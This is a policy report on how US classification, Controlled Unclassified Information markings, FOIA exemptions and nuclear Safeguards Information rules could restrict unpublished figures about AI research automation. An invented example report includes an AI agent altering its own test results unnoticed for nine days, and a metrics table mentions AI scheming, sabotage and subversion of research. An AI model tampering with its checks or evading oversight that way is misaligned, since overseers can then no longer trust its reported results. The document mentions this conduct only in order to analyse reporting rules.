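# Controls short of classification for sensitive information about AI progress

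## What AI progress information is and how the law can restrict it

A government that wants to keep something secret usually classifies it. In the United States, an official marks the information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and only people with security clearances may read it. Governments also have milder tools, called intermediate controls, which are legal or informal restrictions on disclosing unclassified information. A government can mark a document for careful handling, treat a conversation with a foreign colleague as an export, take reports from companies in confidence, or ask people to keep quiet. Most of these controls were developed for information about nuclear plants, banks, weapons and cryptography. A newer question is whether they suit information about how fast AI is speeding up AI research.

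### AI research automation

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop new AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) splits this work into four stages: finding and choosing research ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analyzing the results. Automation can range from an AI system suggesting a hypothesis to a team of AI systems doing all of the work.

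Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, already use their own models to help develop new ones. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) describes a closed workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University, held in July 2025. One participant from a frontier developer had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone. OpenAI has said it aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

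People care about the pace of AI progress because better AI could speed up the research that produces still better AI. The workshop participants disagreed about whether progress would accelerate or level off, but they broadly agreed that extreme acceleration is possible and that governments should prepare for it.

### Why the pace is sensitive

The obvious reason for companies to keep this information secret is that competitors can use it. A company that knows how quickly a rival's research is moving can estimate how far behind it is and roughly how long it has to catch up. Competitors can also use figures on computing power ("compute") to work out a company's resources and how productive its researchers are. Chan and colleagues note that in 2024 many frontier developers stopped disclosing the compute used for their main training runs.

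Rival states are another concern. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a presidential directive to guard frontier models, and the data centers that run them, from foreign adversaries. A few days earlier, the White House's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), had made it US policy to protect American ingenuity and intellectual property from theft by adversaries. Both documents deal mostly with things a spy could steal and use. Nobody can build anything with a speedup figure, but a foreign government could act on one by funding a crash program or aiming its spies at whichever company is ahead. That harm is plausible, but indirect and hard to spell out in advance.

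The public, however, has an interest in seeing information about AI progress. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe how much AI accelerates AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains. They suggest that planners who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research, which planners can do only if they know how much has been automated. At present, Toner and colleagues found, outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", and an enormous acceleration could happen inside a company with few visible effects until its systems began operating outside the company.

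Companies have reasons not to be the first to measure and share their speedup. Sarma and colleagues describe a collective action problem in which a developer that does so alone may lose ground to competitors or attract regulators.

Published figures would give better warning than none, but not a reliable one. Many of the available measures lag behind events, and they can also miss the important change. For example, AI could do nearly all the tasks in a research program while one human activity, such as setting the overall direction, still limits the pace. Automating that activity might speed up research dramatically but barely change the figures. Experts who start from different assumptions about how AI research works may also draw opposite conclusions from the same data.

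### Four kinds of information

"AI secrets" covers at least four things, and a rule that suits one may be useless for another.

A progress metric is a number describing how far or how fast AI research automation has progressed, such as a research speedup. Anyone who hears the number once can remember and repeat it, so restricting access to the document that contains it offers only limited protection.

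A safety incident is an event in which an AI system does something harmful or forbidden, such as sabotaging an experiment. A record of the incident may reveal a weakness to attackers, or it may only be embarrassing.

Research methods are the closest of the four to an ordinary trade secret, because a competitor who learns a better way to train a model can use it the next day.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. But they are stored in very large files, and a company can protect files with access lists and monitoring, which it can't do for something said in conversation.

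These categories overlap somewhat. A count of safety incidents is also a progress metric, and the size of an improvement can reveal that a new method exists.

### Fourteen ways to measure automation

The fullest list of progress metrics comes from Chan and colleagues, who propose fourteen and rate how sensitive each would be to share.

| No. | Metric | What it measures | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
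| 1 | AI research tests | Scores on tasks such as replicating papers and picking ideas to test | Low |
| 2 | Comparison with humans | Results of AI alone, humans alone and mixed teams on research tasks | Low to moderate |
| 3 | Oversight red-teaming | How often a company's oversight catches an AI that testers have told to subvert research | Low to moderate |
| 4 | Misalignment tests | How prone models are to cheating, scheming or sabotage, and how capable of it | Low to moderate |
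| 5 | Compute efficiency | The yearly fall in compute needed to reach a given score | Low to moderate |
| 6 | Staff views | Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Low |
| 7 | High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as launching a training run | High |
| 8 | Researcher time | Hours spent on research itself and on directing or checking AI | Low to moderate |
| 9 | Oversight retrospectives | The share of AI-generated work with defects, by level of review | Moderate to high |
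| 10 | Subversion incidents | The number and severity of AI systems' attempts to undermine real research | Moderate to high |
| 11 | Headcount and performance | The number and seniority of researchers, and the spread of their performance | Moderate to high |
| 12 | Compute use | The split of compute among training, experiments, internal AI use and customers | High |
| 13 | Capital share | Compute costs as a percentage of all research spending | Moderate |
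| 14 | Permission lists | What AI systems may do, and which actions need human approval | Moderate to high |

Some of these metrics are easy to produce. To calculate the capital share, a company divides its compute costs for research by its total research spending. A company that spends $3 billion of a $4 billion research budget on compute has a capital share of 75%. The share should rise as AI takes over work from people, but it could also rise because chips got more expensive, which is one reason to read the metrics together.

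Sensitivity depends on detail as well as subject. A general statement that AI systems cannot change production code on their own is safer to release than a full list of their permissions, and an industry-wide average for compute efficiency reveals less than one company's figure. Commercial sensitivity or employees' privacy could justify sharing the more delicate metrics only with a select group such as outside auditors or key government decision makers. The paper identifies four of the fourteen metrics (numbers 7, 10, 12 and 13) as candidates for confidential reporting to governments.

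The ratings mostly reflect how disclosure would harm the company, through lost advantage, bad publicity or exposed security holes. Rival states appear in none of the explanations. Someone rating the same list for national security might well order it differently. For example, staff estimates of speedup get a low rating because they are subjective and of little use to competitors, but a foreign intelligence service might want them more than most other items on the list.

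### An invented quarterly report

The report below is an invented example to show how the law would apply to specific information. Its figures do not describe any real developer.

- **Entry A.** Research runs 2.5 times as fast with AI as it would without.
- **Entry B.** 60% of experiments run without human review.
- **Entry C.** A new training method cuts the compute needed by two thirds.
- **Entry D.** An AI agent altered its own test results, and nobody noticed for nine days.

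Suppose that a private frontier developer wrote it for its own managers, with no government contract and no government data.

Entry A is a plain progress metric. A project that would have taken ten months now takes four. The number's reliability depends on its source. If the company asked its researchers for the estimate, it is the same measure as metric 6 and may be too high, because people can overestimate how much a new tool helps them.

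Entry B is also a progress metric, close to metrics 9 and 14. An investor would read it as evidence of automation, while a safety regulator would read it as a gap in oversight.

Entry C contains both the size of the efficiency gain (training now needs a third of the compute) and the method that produced it. The company could announce the size of the gain and keep the method secret, although a competitor who knows about the gain has good reason to look for the method.

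Entry D is a safety incident. The nine days matter at least as much as the tampering because they measure the company's oversight. The report contains no model weights, and a real one wouldn't either. Weights come up mainly because so many existing rules were written for them or for physical goods.

### What classification can reach

The US classification system rests almost wholly on executive orders, which are a president's instructions to the executive branch. Lauren Harper, writing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification* (2026), names nuclear weapons information as the main exception. The governing order is President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). It sets four conditions, and information must meet all of them:

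1. An official with the authority to classify makes the decision.
2. The US government owns the information, controls it, produced it, or had someone else produce it on the government's behalf.
3. It falls into one of eight categories.
4. The official determines that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The level depends on the expected harm: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret.

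Information about AI can fairly easily meet the subject-matter condition, because one of the eight categories is scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security. The company owns the invented report, produced it for itself and keeps it on its own servers, so the report fails the second condition. An official who thought entry A was dangerous could not classify it, however good the reasons. The order has this limit because it is meant to set rules for the government's own secrets. Research that the company did under contract for the Defense Department would meet the condition, since it would be information produced for the government.

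The executive order of June 2026 directs agencies to set up a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The government can classify these assessments because they belong to it from the start. The White House chose a voluntary framework with nondisclosure terms for access to the models themselves, and expressly declined to authorize mandatory licensing. By the same logic, if an agency measured a developer's research speedup itself, the agency's figure could be classified even if the developer's own figure for the same thing was not.

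Even if the government controlled the invented report, officials could not classify it to prevent embarrassment to a company or to restrain competition, the two motives a developer would be most likely to have. To classify entry D, they would need some other ground, such as a weakness that an attacker could exploit. They also may not classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security, or any information when there is significant doubt about the need to classify it. However, Obama's order allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the combination reveals something new. An agency that had lawfully gathered speedup figures from five developers might be able to classify the combined table on that basis.

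### How Restricted Data differs

Restricted Data, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954's category for information about nuclear weapons and related subjects, has no ownership condition. It covers "all data" on three subjects, which the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* lists as atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (the material that fuels weapons and reactors), and the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is called "born classified" because the statute treats it as secret from the moment it exists, even if a physicist working alone creates it.

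In practice, this involves more of a decision than the phrase suggests. The department's current rules, in eCFR's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, require that new information concern one of the three subjects and that its release pose "undue risk to the common defense and security". Officials weigh whether knowledgeable people already know the information, whether it would help an adversary build a weapon, and what the public would gain from its release. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may decide on privately generated information, and they must do so in writing. The department must then announce in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, that it has made a determination, but it need not reveal any details.

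So the ordinary classification rules can cover AI research, but not a private company's papers. The nuclear rules can reach those papers, but they don't cover AI research, and it would take an act of Congress to extend Restricted Data to include it.

### When an agency holds a copy

If the developer sends its report to a federal agency, the report could become public under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal agency records, subject to nine exemptions. Four of those exemptions are relevant here.

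- **Exemption 1** covers properly classified records, which, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* explains, means records that meet the four conditions above.
- **Exemption 3** covers records that another federal statute specifically protects, and the same group's *Exemption 3* counts hundreds of such statutes.
- **Exemption 4** covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information, which CSOSA's *FOIA*, a federal agency's guide to the act, describes as information that could harm a company's competitive position or business interests.
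- **Exemption 8** covers examination, operating and condition reports prepared by or for the agencies that supervise financial institutions, in the wording that FindLaw reproduces from a federal regulation.

Entry C seems to fit exemption 4 well. Entry D fits less well, because an account of an agent tampering with tests is not obviously commercial information. Exemption 8 would not help an AI company, but it is broad, and anyone designing a confidential reporting system for AI might want to copy it.

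An exemption gives the agency grounds to refuse a request. It does not, on its own, stop the company or its employees from talking.

### Five questions for any control

The first question about a control is whose information it covers, because a harsh penalty does nothing to protect a private developer's own figures if the rule never applies to them.

Legal restrictions differ in whom they bind. A company may have a duty that its employees don't, and a journalist who receives a leaked number may have no duty at all. Classification relies largely on people who have agreed to it, since everyone with authorized access must sign a nondisclosure agreement.

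A control's rules on who may still see the information determine whether it allows access for the select group of readers that Chan and colleagues have in mind. To see classified material, a person needs a favorable eligibility decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know the information, so an outside auditor or a state regulator without a clearance would normally be excluded.

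Penalties for breaking the rules on classified information range from administrative sanctions, such as losing access, to criminal prosecution. A company faces no legal penalty for declining an informal government request, although one that depends on the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse.

People with authorized access to classified information can challenge its status and appeal to an interagency panel, as part of a larger oversight system. For Restricted Data, an agency must give the challenger a first response within 60 days, and eCFR also allows members of the public to propose declassification. A proposal must describe the information, which is difficult for people who don't know it exists.

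## Controlled Unclassified Information markings

Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) is the US government's system for protecting sensitive information that isn't classified, such as Social Security numbers, police files and descriptions of weak points in critical infrastructure. An agency marks the document, and anyone authorized to hold it must follow a common set of handling rules. An official who wanted to keep a company's figure about AI research automation quiet, but had no grounds to classify it, would probably think of CUI first. CUI can protect the government's copy of the figure, but not the copy in the company's own files unless the company produced the figure for the government.

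### The labels CUI replaced

Before 2010, agencies made up their own labels for sensitive unclassified documents. The Federation of American Scientists lists "sensitive but unclassified" and "for official use only" among them and says there were over a hundred others. A 2009 report found that many of the categories had no clear public definition, according to the Center for Effective Government's *New Executive Order Reforms Controlled Unclassified Information*. An official who received a document with an unfamiliar label might not know who else could see it, so the labels obstructed sharing inside the government as well as outside it.

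In December 2005, President George W. Bush told agencies to standardize their procedures, but the government took nearly five years to settle on a system. A draft order from July 2010 would have made CUI very similar to classification. Agencies could have imposed controls whenever they saw a "compelling need", which the draft did not define. Readers would have had to show a form of "need to know", and people who disclosed the information without permission could have faced administrative or criminal penalties. FAS called this "another level of classification, by another name". Under that order, an agency worried about AI progress could probably have controlled any figure in its files just by asserting a compelling need.

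The Obama administration consulted public interest groups and dropped all of these features. In the final version, Executive Order 13556, *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010), President Obama called the old arrangements an "inefficient, confusing patchwork". The order gives agencies no new power to withhold information. They may use the marking only where an existing law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits protection, and they must leave information unmarked if there is significant doubt about whether it qualifies.

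### How information becomes CUI

*Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (eCFR, 2016), the regulation at 32 CFR Part 2002, contains the working rules. To qualify as CUI, information must first have been created by or be held by the government, or by someone else on its behalf. Second, a law, regulation or government-wide policy must require or specifically permit agencies to control the information. An agency head's general authority to run the agency or assess risks is not enough. Permission can be indirect, as in a statute under which an agency "may" release certain records and is therefore also free to withhold them.

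The information must also fit a category in the CUI registry, a public list that cites the legal basis for each category. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, maintains it. In 2017 the registry had 129 categories and subcategories based on more than 400 laws and regulations, according to FAS's *A Bumpy Road for Controlled Unclassified Information*. Agencies had originally proposed more than 2,200. The list includes Safeguards Information and Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, two nuclear security categories with their own statutes.

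An official then marks each page that contains CUI with a banner reading "CONTROLLED" or "CUI". The first page also names the agency that made the decision. Information that qualifies is still CUI even if someone forgets to mark it or paraphrases it in a new document. The rule on paraphrasing matters for progress metrics because people can easily copy a single number from one report into another. Agencies may not use the marking to conceal negligence or ineptitude, or to spare themselves or their partners embarrassment.

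CUI Basic, the default set of handling rules, requires holders to keep the information under their direct control or behind at least one physical barrier, and to take reasonable care that nobody overhears them discussing it. CUI Specified applies where the law covering a category sets its own handling rules, which may be stricter than the default or just different.

eCFR's text is much more relaxed about sharing than the rules for classified material. Nobody needs a security clearance. Holders can normally share CUI Basic with anyone who has a "lawful Government purpose" for it, which includes the lawful work of state and local authorities, and the regulation directs them to encourage such access. A state regulator could therefore read a CUI document, and so could an outside auditor whom an agency had brought in under an agreement. Agencies can narrow the audience, for example to federal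 employees, but only with limits that the registry lists, and only the agency that designated the information may apply them. Congress and the courts can receive CUI without signing anything.

Agencies should remove the controls, or "decontrol" the information, as soon as practicable. Where feasible, they must mark the document from the start with a date or event that ends the controls. This would suit progress metrics, which go out of date quickly. For example, an agency could let the controls on a quarterly speedup figure lapse after a year. A leak doesn't end the controls, so officials would have to keep protecting a figure even after a newspaper had published it.

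People who hold CUI and think the marking is wrong can challenge it, anonymously if they wish. The regulation sets no fixed deadline for the agency's answer, whereas challenges involving Restricted Data have a 60-day deadline. If they disagree with the answer, they can take the dispute to ISOO, and from there to the president. ISOO also considers complaints from outside the government.

### How the duties reach companies

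The regulation binds federal agencies directly, but companies only through contracts, grants and other agreements. If an agency has to share CUI with a company and can't get an agreement, it can only strongly encourage the company to protect the information. The regulation creates no general offense of leaking CUI, so penalties depend on the agreement or on the law on which the CUI category is based.

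The usual security standard for CUI Basic on a company's own computers is Special Publication 800-171 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Defense contractors have had to follow it since 2017, according to *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. The contract clause that imposes the standard, DFARS 252.204-7012, currently requires 110 security controls and a report to the government within 72 hours of discovering a cyber incident. A contractor that lies about its compliance risks a suit under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government.

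The Defense Department planned to require many contractors to get outside certification from November 10, 2026. In July it froze the plan after government research suggested that many businesses would leave defense work, DefenseScoop reported. The freeze was still in place at the end of August, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). Contractors must still assess themselves and comply with the existing clause.

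Civilian agencies have no equivalent standard clause. The FAR Council, which writes the government-wide contracting rules, proposed one in January 2025 (Federal Register, *Federal Acquisition Regulation Controlled Unclassified Information*, 2025) and published a revised version in June 2026. Under the revision, an agency would list each contract's CUI on a standard form. The contractor would have to meet a newer edition of the NIST standard, report incidents within 72 hours (the first draft allowed eight hours) and pass these duties on to subcontractors that handle the information. The rule was still pending on October 7, when *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reported that it could arrive as soon as the end of the year.

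The standard form responds to a long-running complaint that contractors often can't tell what counts as CUI. An industry source told Starks that agencies don't always mark it clearly. Even with the form, a contractor that believed it had found unmarked CUI would have to notify the government and protect the information until an official decided whether it was CUI. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, has asked the council for objective signs that information is likely to be unmarked CUI. Figures on research speedups would be hard to judge because they look like ordinary management statistics.

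Some agencies have resisted the program too. In 2017 officials from the CIA and the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments sent ISOO a letter of objections, FAS reported. They complained of unclear governance, costs in the billions of dollars, gaps in coverage, and the difficulty of marking documents that mix CUI with classified material. Mark Bradley, then ISOO's director, replied that the government had already dealt with these problems or could.

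The program has survived, and in September 2026 ISOO (2026) told agencies that they must all have a CUI program and report on it every year. ISOO has also merged its guidance on CUI with its guidance on classified information because, it said, both have national security implications. This is a shift in emphasis from 2017, when FAS described CUI as information that needed protection for reasons other than national security.

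### The example report on three routes

If the example report never leaves the developer, none of its four entries is CUI. CUI does not include information that a private company "possesses and maintains in its own systems", unless the information came from an agency or was created or held for one. The developer paid for this research and did it for its own purposes, and no agency can make the entries CUI by deciding that they are dangerous. Stamping "CUI" on the report would have no legal effect. An employee who disclosed entry A might break a confidentiality agreement, but not a CUI rule. Selling an agency access to a chatbot would not change this, because the agency is not buying the company's internal research figures.

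Now suppose the developer voluntarily sends the report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. The government then possesses a copy, which satisfies the first test. That test is easier to meet than the equivalent condition for classification, because an agency can possess a report without owning or controlling the information in it. CAISI would still need a registry category with a legal basis that covers the entry. The table lists the most likely candidates, including some that would matter mainly under a contract.

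| Entry | Category that might fit | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A. Speedup of 2.5 times | General Proprietary Business Information | Weak if the developer has already shared the figure freely |
| B. 60% of experiments without human review | General Proprietary Business Information | The same, and the marking might appear to hide poor oversight |
| C. New training method | General Proprietary Business Information, Export Controlled or Controlled Technical Information | The second depends on export rules, the third on a military or space use |
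| D. Undetected tampering | Information Systems Vulnerability Information | The entry would have to reveal a usable weakness, and the laws behind the category would have to cover a private company's systems |

Entry C is the easiest to categorize, since a valuable research method is what people usually mean by proprietary information. Entry D is the hardest. Knowing only that an agent altered its test results and that nobody noticed for nine days would not help an attacker much. There would be a stronger case for protecting a full account of how the agent avoided detection, because it would be much more useful to an attacker.

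If CAISI did mark the report, its staff would have to protect their copy, though they could share it with other agencies that had a lawful purpose. The marking would not restrict the developer's copy. The sentence "research runs 2.5 times as fast" would be CUI in CAISI's files, but the developer's chief executive could announce it publicly at any time. This arrangement works well for a company that wants to confide in the government. It is less useful to a government that wants to keep the figure from a foreign rival, because it protects only against leaks from the government. The main source of leaks is probably the company, since the people who know most about its research work there.

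On the third route, the Defense Department pays the developer to study and report on how much AI speeds up the developer's work on military software. Because the developer creates this information for the government, its own copy can be CUI too. The defense clause would then apply to the computers that hold it, and the company would have 72 hours to report a breach by hackers. Federal funding alone wouldn't make the information CUI, however, because it would still have to fit a category. Entry C might count as Controlled Technical Information if the method had a military use. Entry A is more doubtful, because a speedup measures productivity and doesn't describe a technology.

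Contractors can also give the government private information. Under the 2026 proposal, they would have to identify any proprietary information they own and provide to the government, so that officials could decide how to protect it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Last Call* (2026). The council has asked companies how this should work, including when such information should count as CUI, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *RFO Rulemaking Gives Contractors a Second Opportunity to Comment*.

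Contracts have limited reach, though. If the developer measured the rest of its research at its own expense, the resulting figure would stay outside the CUI system. A developer could also turn the work down if it disliked the terms. The Defense Department's retreat on certification suggests that officials take this risk seriously, even with companies that depend on defense work far more than most frontier developers do.

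### Why a marking does not defeat a FOIA request

Once an agency has the report, anyone can request it under FOIA. Obama's order provides that the "mere fact" of a CUI designation has no bearing on decisions under disclosure laws, and the regulation applies this directly to FOIA. Officials must decide from the document's contents whether one of the nine exemptions covers it. They also may not cite FOIA as the authority for marking something CUI, because an agency could then mark a document on the grounds that it might be exempt and withhold it because of the marking.

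An official handling a request for the example report would therefore ignore the marking and review each entry. Exemption 4 is the natural fit for entry C and might also cover entries A and B. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer seeking protection would do better to get a written assurance of privacy from CAISI than to rely on a marking. Even with that assurance, entry D might not count as commercial information.

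A report released under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) could still be CUI in the agency's own files, because a FOIA response does not automatically count as public release. Staff might then have to keep safeguarding a document that a journalist was free to publish. A CUI marking does not change whistleblower protections or give an agency grounds to refuse a request from Congress.

Markings could still influence FOIA decisions in practice. Harry Cooper, a former CIA classification official, argued in a 2017 paper that CUI would increase secrecy. According to Cooper, reviewers often missed obscure laws that blocked a record's release, and a CUI marking would point them to the right one. Cooper therefore expected agencies to use exemption 3 more. Bradley answered that CUI categories are not equivalent to FOIA exemptions, and that a public registry would expose agencies' decisions to scrutiny.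 Bradley was right about the law, but Cooper was describing what a busy reviewer would do. The effect Cooper feared requires a relevant secrecy statute, and a marking for ordinary business information would mostly point the reviewer back to exemption 4.

### What an AI category would need

An agency that wanted a registry category for AI research automation would first need a legal authority that required or permitted the controls, and getting one would be the hardest step. Its senior CUI official would then submit that authority to ISOO, which would approve the category and publish it. ISOO could not reject the proposal on the grounds that the secrecy was unwise, since the order's text in the Federal Register forbids it to reject information that meets the legal requirement. In September 2017 the registry gained a subcategory for unclassified CIA information that included employees' names,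 titles and salaries.

The president could supply the authority for a CUI marking fairly quickly through a government-wide policy, or an agency with suitable powers could issue a regulation. Either would be enough to support handling rules for the government's copies. But exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act requires a statute, so a requester could still obtain any figure that no other exemption covered.

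An act of Congress could do both jobs. It could also set Specified handling rules, with outside auditors and state regulators as permitted readers and a date when the controls end. The drafters would have to define the information carefully, because a category for "AI progress" would include benchmark scores that companies publish every week. A category limited to unpublished, company-specific measures of automation would cover entries A and B. None of this would apply to the developer's own copy unless Congress also put a duty on the company itself, as it did for the security plans of civilian nuclear plants.

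## Nuclear Safeguards Information and Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information

Two sections of the Atomic Energy Act restrict technical information that isn't classified. Section 147, from 1980, protects Safeguards Information, which is mostly the details of how civilian nuclear companies guard their plants and materials. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the independent agency that licenses those companies, enforces it. Section 148, from 1981, protects Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI), which concerns the government's nuclear weapons complex. The Department of Energy enforces it. Section 147 is the better model for AI because it makes private companies protect documents they wrote themselves. But Congress wrote it to protect information about guards, locks and alarms, so a close copy for AI wouldn't cover the speedup figure in the example report.

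### Why Congress passed them

The commission had asked for section 147 several years before Congress passed it. Congress made most of its changes to the proposal to keep restrictions to a minimum, according to *Public Law 96-295, the NRC's FY 1980 Authorization Act* (Shapar, 1980), a memo by the agency's legal director.

In a letter signed by its chairman, Joseph Hendrie, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) had argued with a House subcommittee over the law's wording. Hendrie wanted the law to cover individual plants' secrets and also general studies, such as one of weaknesses in an alarm used at many unnamed plants. Congress left out the general studies, and the final text covers only information that "specifically identifies" a particular company's detailed arrangements.

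They also disagreed about how strong a likelihood of harm the agency should have to show. Richardson Preyer, the subcommittee's chairman, had suggested requiring that disclosure be "likely to" have a significant adverse effect. Hendrie replied that the agency might then have to prove a better than even chance that disclosure would endanger the public by helping a thief or saboteur, and added, "I doubt that is provable." Plants have guards because an attack is possible and could be very dangerous, even though nobody can show that one is probable. The commission preferred "could have", and Congress settled on "could reasonably be expected to have", stricter than the commission's wording but looser than Preyer's.

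Another dispute concerned shipments of spent fuel, the highly radioactive fuel that reactors have used up. Dircks told the commissioners in *Withholding of NRC Spent Fuel Route Information from Public Disclosure* that the commission had been keeping the routes secret. In the House debate, Representative Moffett asked whether the bill would cover the routes and times of specific shipments. Representative Udall, who was managing the bill, said it would, but agreed that it would not cover general information such as the usual routes, quantities and frequency. On its face, the final law allows more disclosure than that, because it gives the commission no power to prohibit disclosure of "the routes and quantities of shipments" of spent fuel and several other materials. Commission staff had been working on options for releasing the routes, but a 1980 Nuclear Regulatory Commission paper concluded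 that the new law had effectively preempted those options. Shapar found the clause ambiguous and thought it reasonable to read it as meaning what Moffett and Udall had agreed. The regulations still protect the schedules and itineraries of specific shipments until ten days after the last shipment in a series.

The U.S. Congress enacted Section 148 in *Public Law 97-90* (1981), which authorized money for the Energy Department's national security programs. The section covers weapon designs that the department had declassified or removed from the Restricted Data category, which suggests that Congress wanted, in part, to let the department keep restricting facts that no longer counted as secret. In 1983 Congress limited the section to defense programs and added court review and quarterly reports.

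### What counts as Safeguards Information

Section 147, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, covers three kinds of detailed information about a company that holds or has applied for a license:

- how it guards and keeps track of special nuclear material
- how it guards other radioactive material, in quantities that the commission considers significant
- how it guards equipment vital to a plant's safety, and where that equipment is.

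The information must also pass a harm test. Its unauthorized disclosure must be reasonably expected to have a "significant adverse effect" on public health and safety or on the common defense and security "by significantly increasing the likelihood of theft, diversion ...". This last requirement limits the power a lot, because a document that would help a competitor, alarm nearby residents or embarrass the company does not qualify unless it would also help someone steal nuclear material or attack a plant.

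The regulations list specific items, such as alarm layouts, patrol routes, lock combinations, and the size and arrival times of the forces that would respond to an attack. They also cover the parts of inspection reports that reveal weaknesses the company hasn't corrected. Once a weakness is corrected, officials assess whether disclosure would still cause problems, for instance at other plants with similar systems. Officials may release general investigation reports after the repairs, unless another law protects the reports.

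### Who must protect it and who can see it

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information*, every licensee, applicant "or other person who produces, receives, or acquires" the information must protect it. A company's security plan is therefore protected as soon as the company writes it, even if no official has seen it. In this respect, Safeguards Information is closer to Restricted Data than to CUI, whose rules don't cover a company's own papers.

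Companies can decide for themselves what qualifies as Safeguards Information, so officials don't have to review every page. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a guide in 2005 to help companies decide. The person who makes the decision must put their name, title and organization on the first page, with the date and a warning about penalties. Removing the protection later requires either the commission's approval or consultation with the person who made the original decision.

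To see the information, most people need all of the following:

1. an established "need to know"
2. an FBI check of their criminal history
3. a background check, or some other approved means of showing that they are trustworthy and reliable.

The Code of Federal Regulations generally requires unattended Safeguards Information to be kept in a locked security container, and it requires the computers that process this information to be isolated from any network that unauthorized people can reach. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Security* compares this treatment to that of classified Confidential information. So people who work with Safeguards Information face many of the same inconveniences, even though it is formally unclassified.

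Any person, "whether or not a licensee", can be fined for breaking the rules. The 1980 act raised the maximum civil penalty from $5,000 to $100,000 per violation. Willful violation is a felony. Employees must keep protecting the information after they leave their jobs. The literal text of the rules would also bind a journalist who acquired a leaked security plan, though applying them that way would raise First Amendment objections.

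### The limits on section 147

Congress attached these conditions to the power:

- The commission must apply "the minimum restrictions needed" to protect public health and safety or the common defense and security.
- It may not use the act to prohibit disclosure of the routes and quantities of the shipments described above.
- It may not use the section to withhold information from authorized committees of Congress.
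- Courts can review its decisions under the same provision that governs FOIA lawsuits.
- Whenever it issues a regulation or order under the section, it must send Congress a report that identifies the type of information, justifies the finding of harm, and explains why the restrictions are the minimum needed, including what alternatives it proposed.

The commission also had to report to Congress every quarter on how it was applying the rules. That duty ended in May 2000 under a general law that terminated many reporting requirements.

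Safeguards Information is exempt from FOIA under exemption 3. Hendrie's draft would have applied "notwithstanding" FOIA, but Congress instead made the section subject to exemption 3, which left requesters able to sue. In an early lawsuit, *Virginia Sunshine Alliance v. NRC* (1981), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let the commission withhold information about local police capabilities and gaps in radiotelephone coverage along spent-fuel routes, because it would show a saboteur "specific vulnerabilities in the routes travelled". The public could still learn roughly where the fuel went. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit affirmed the decision the same year, for the same reasons.

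### What changed after September 2001

After the attacks of September 11, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expanded the system by issuing orders to companies, and in 2008 it wrote the changes into its regulations. According to *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2008), the orders applied to companies that the rules had never covered, such as some manufacturers of products containing radioactive material, and protected more types of information at companies already in the system. The new rule expressly covered information about uncorrected weaknesses in security systems.

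The commission created a less strict category, Safeguards Information–Modified Handling, for lower-risk material. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information—Modified Handling* allows a locked file drawer instead of a security container, and a company computer with password protection or encryption instead of an isolated machine, but the background checks are the same as under the full rules.

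Congress extended the fingerprinting requirement in 2005. Until then, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could require fingerprints only through companies that operated nuclear power reactors or had applied to operate them. The commission exempted several groups from the checks, including members of Congress doing oversight, state and local officials who plan for emergencies, and some foreign representatives. It said that delaying their access would harm inspections, oversight and emergency response. Some of these groups already had access under an earlier version of the Code of Federal Regulations, which included governors, members of congressional committees and international nuclear inspectors.

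Members of the public fared less well. The Center for Effective Government's *Nuclear Commission Expands Secrecy Provisions* describes a group that asked about a facility's plan to waive some security measures for shipments of nuclear fuel rods. The commission refused, partly because the group had no "need to know". Few members of the public could meet that test, however good their reasons for asking. Participants in a formal commission hearing have somewhat better prospects, because the presiding official can settle disputes about their need to know.

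The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also withholds security information that doesn't qualify under section 147. From 2004 it developed guidance on "sensitive unclassified non-safeguards information", and its *Withholding of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Power Reactors* describes how the guidance applies to power plants. Some details of how companies protect nuclear material fall into this category, and the commission's rules protect them in the same way as commercial information. The limits in section 147 apply only to that section, so Congress did not stop the commission from withholding more under other powers. Drafters of a similar law for AI would need to decide whether its limits should also apply to the responsible agency's other powers to withhold information.

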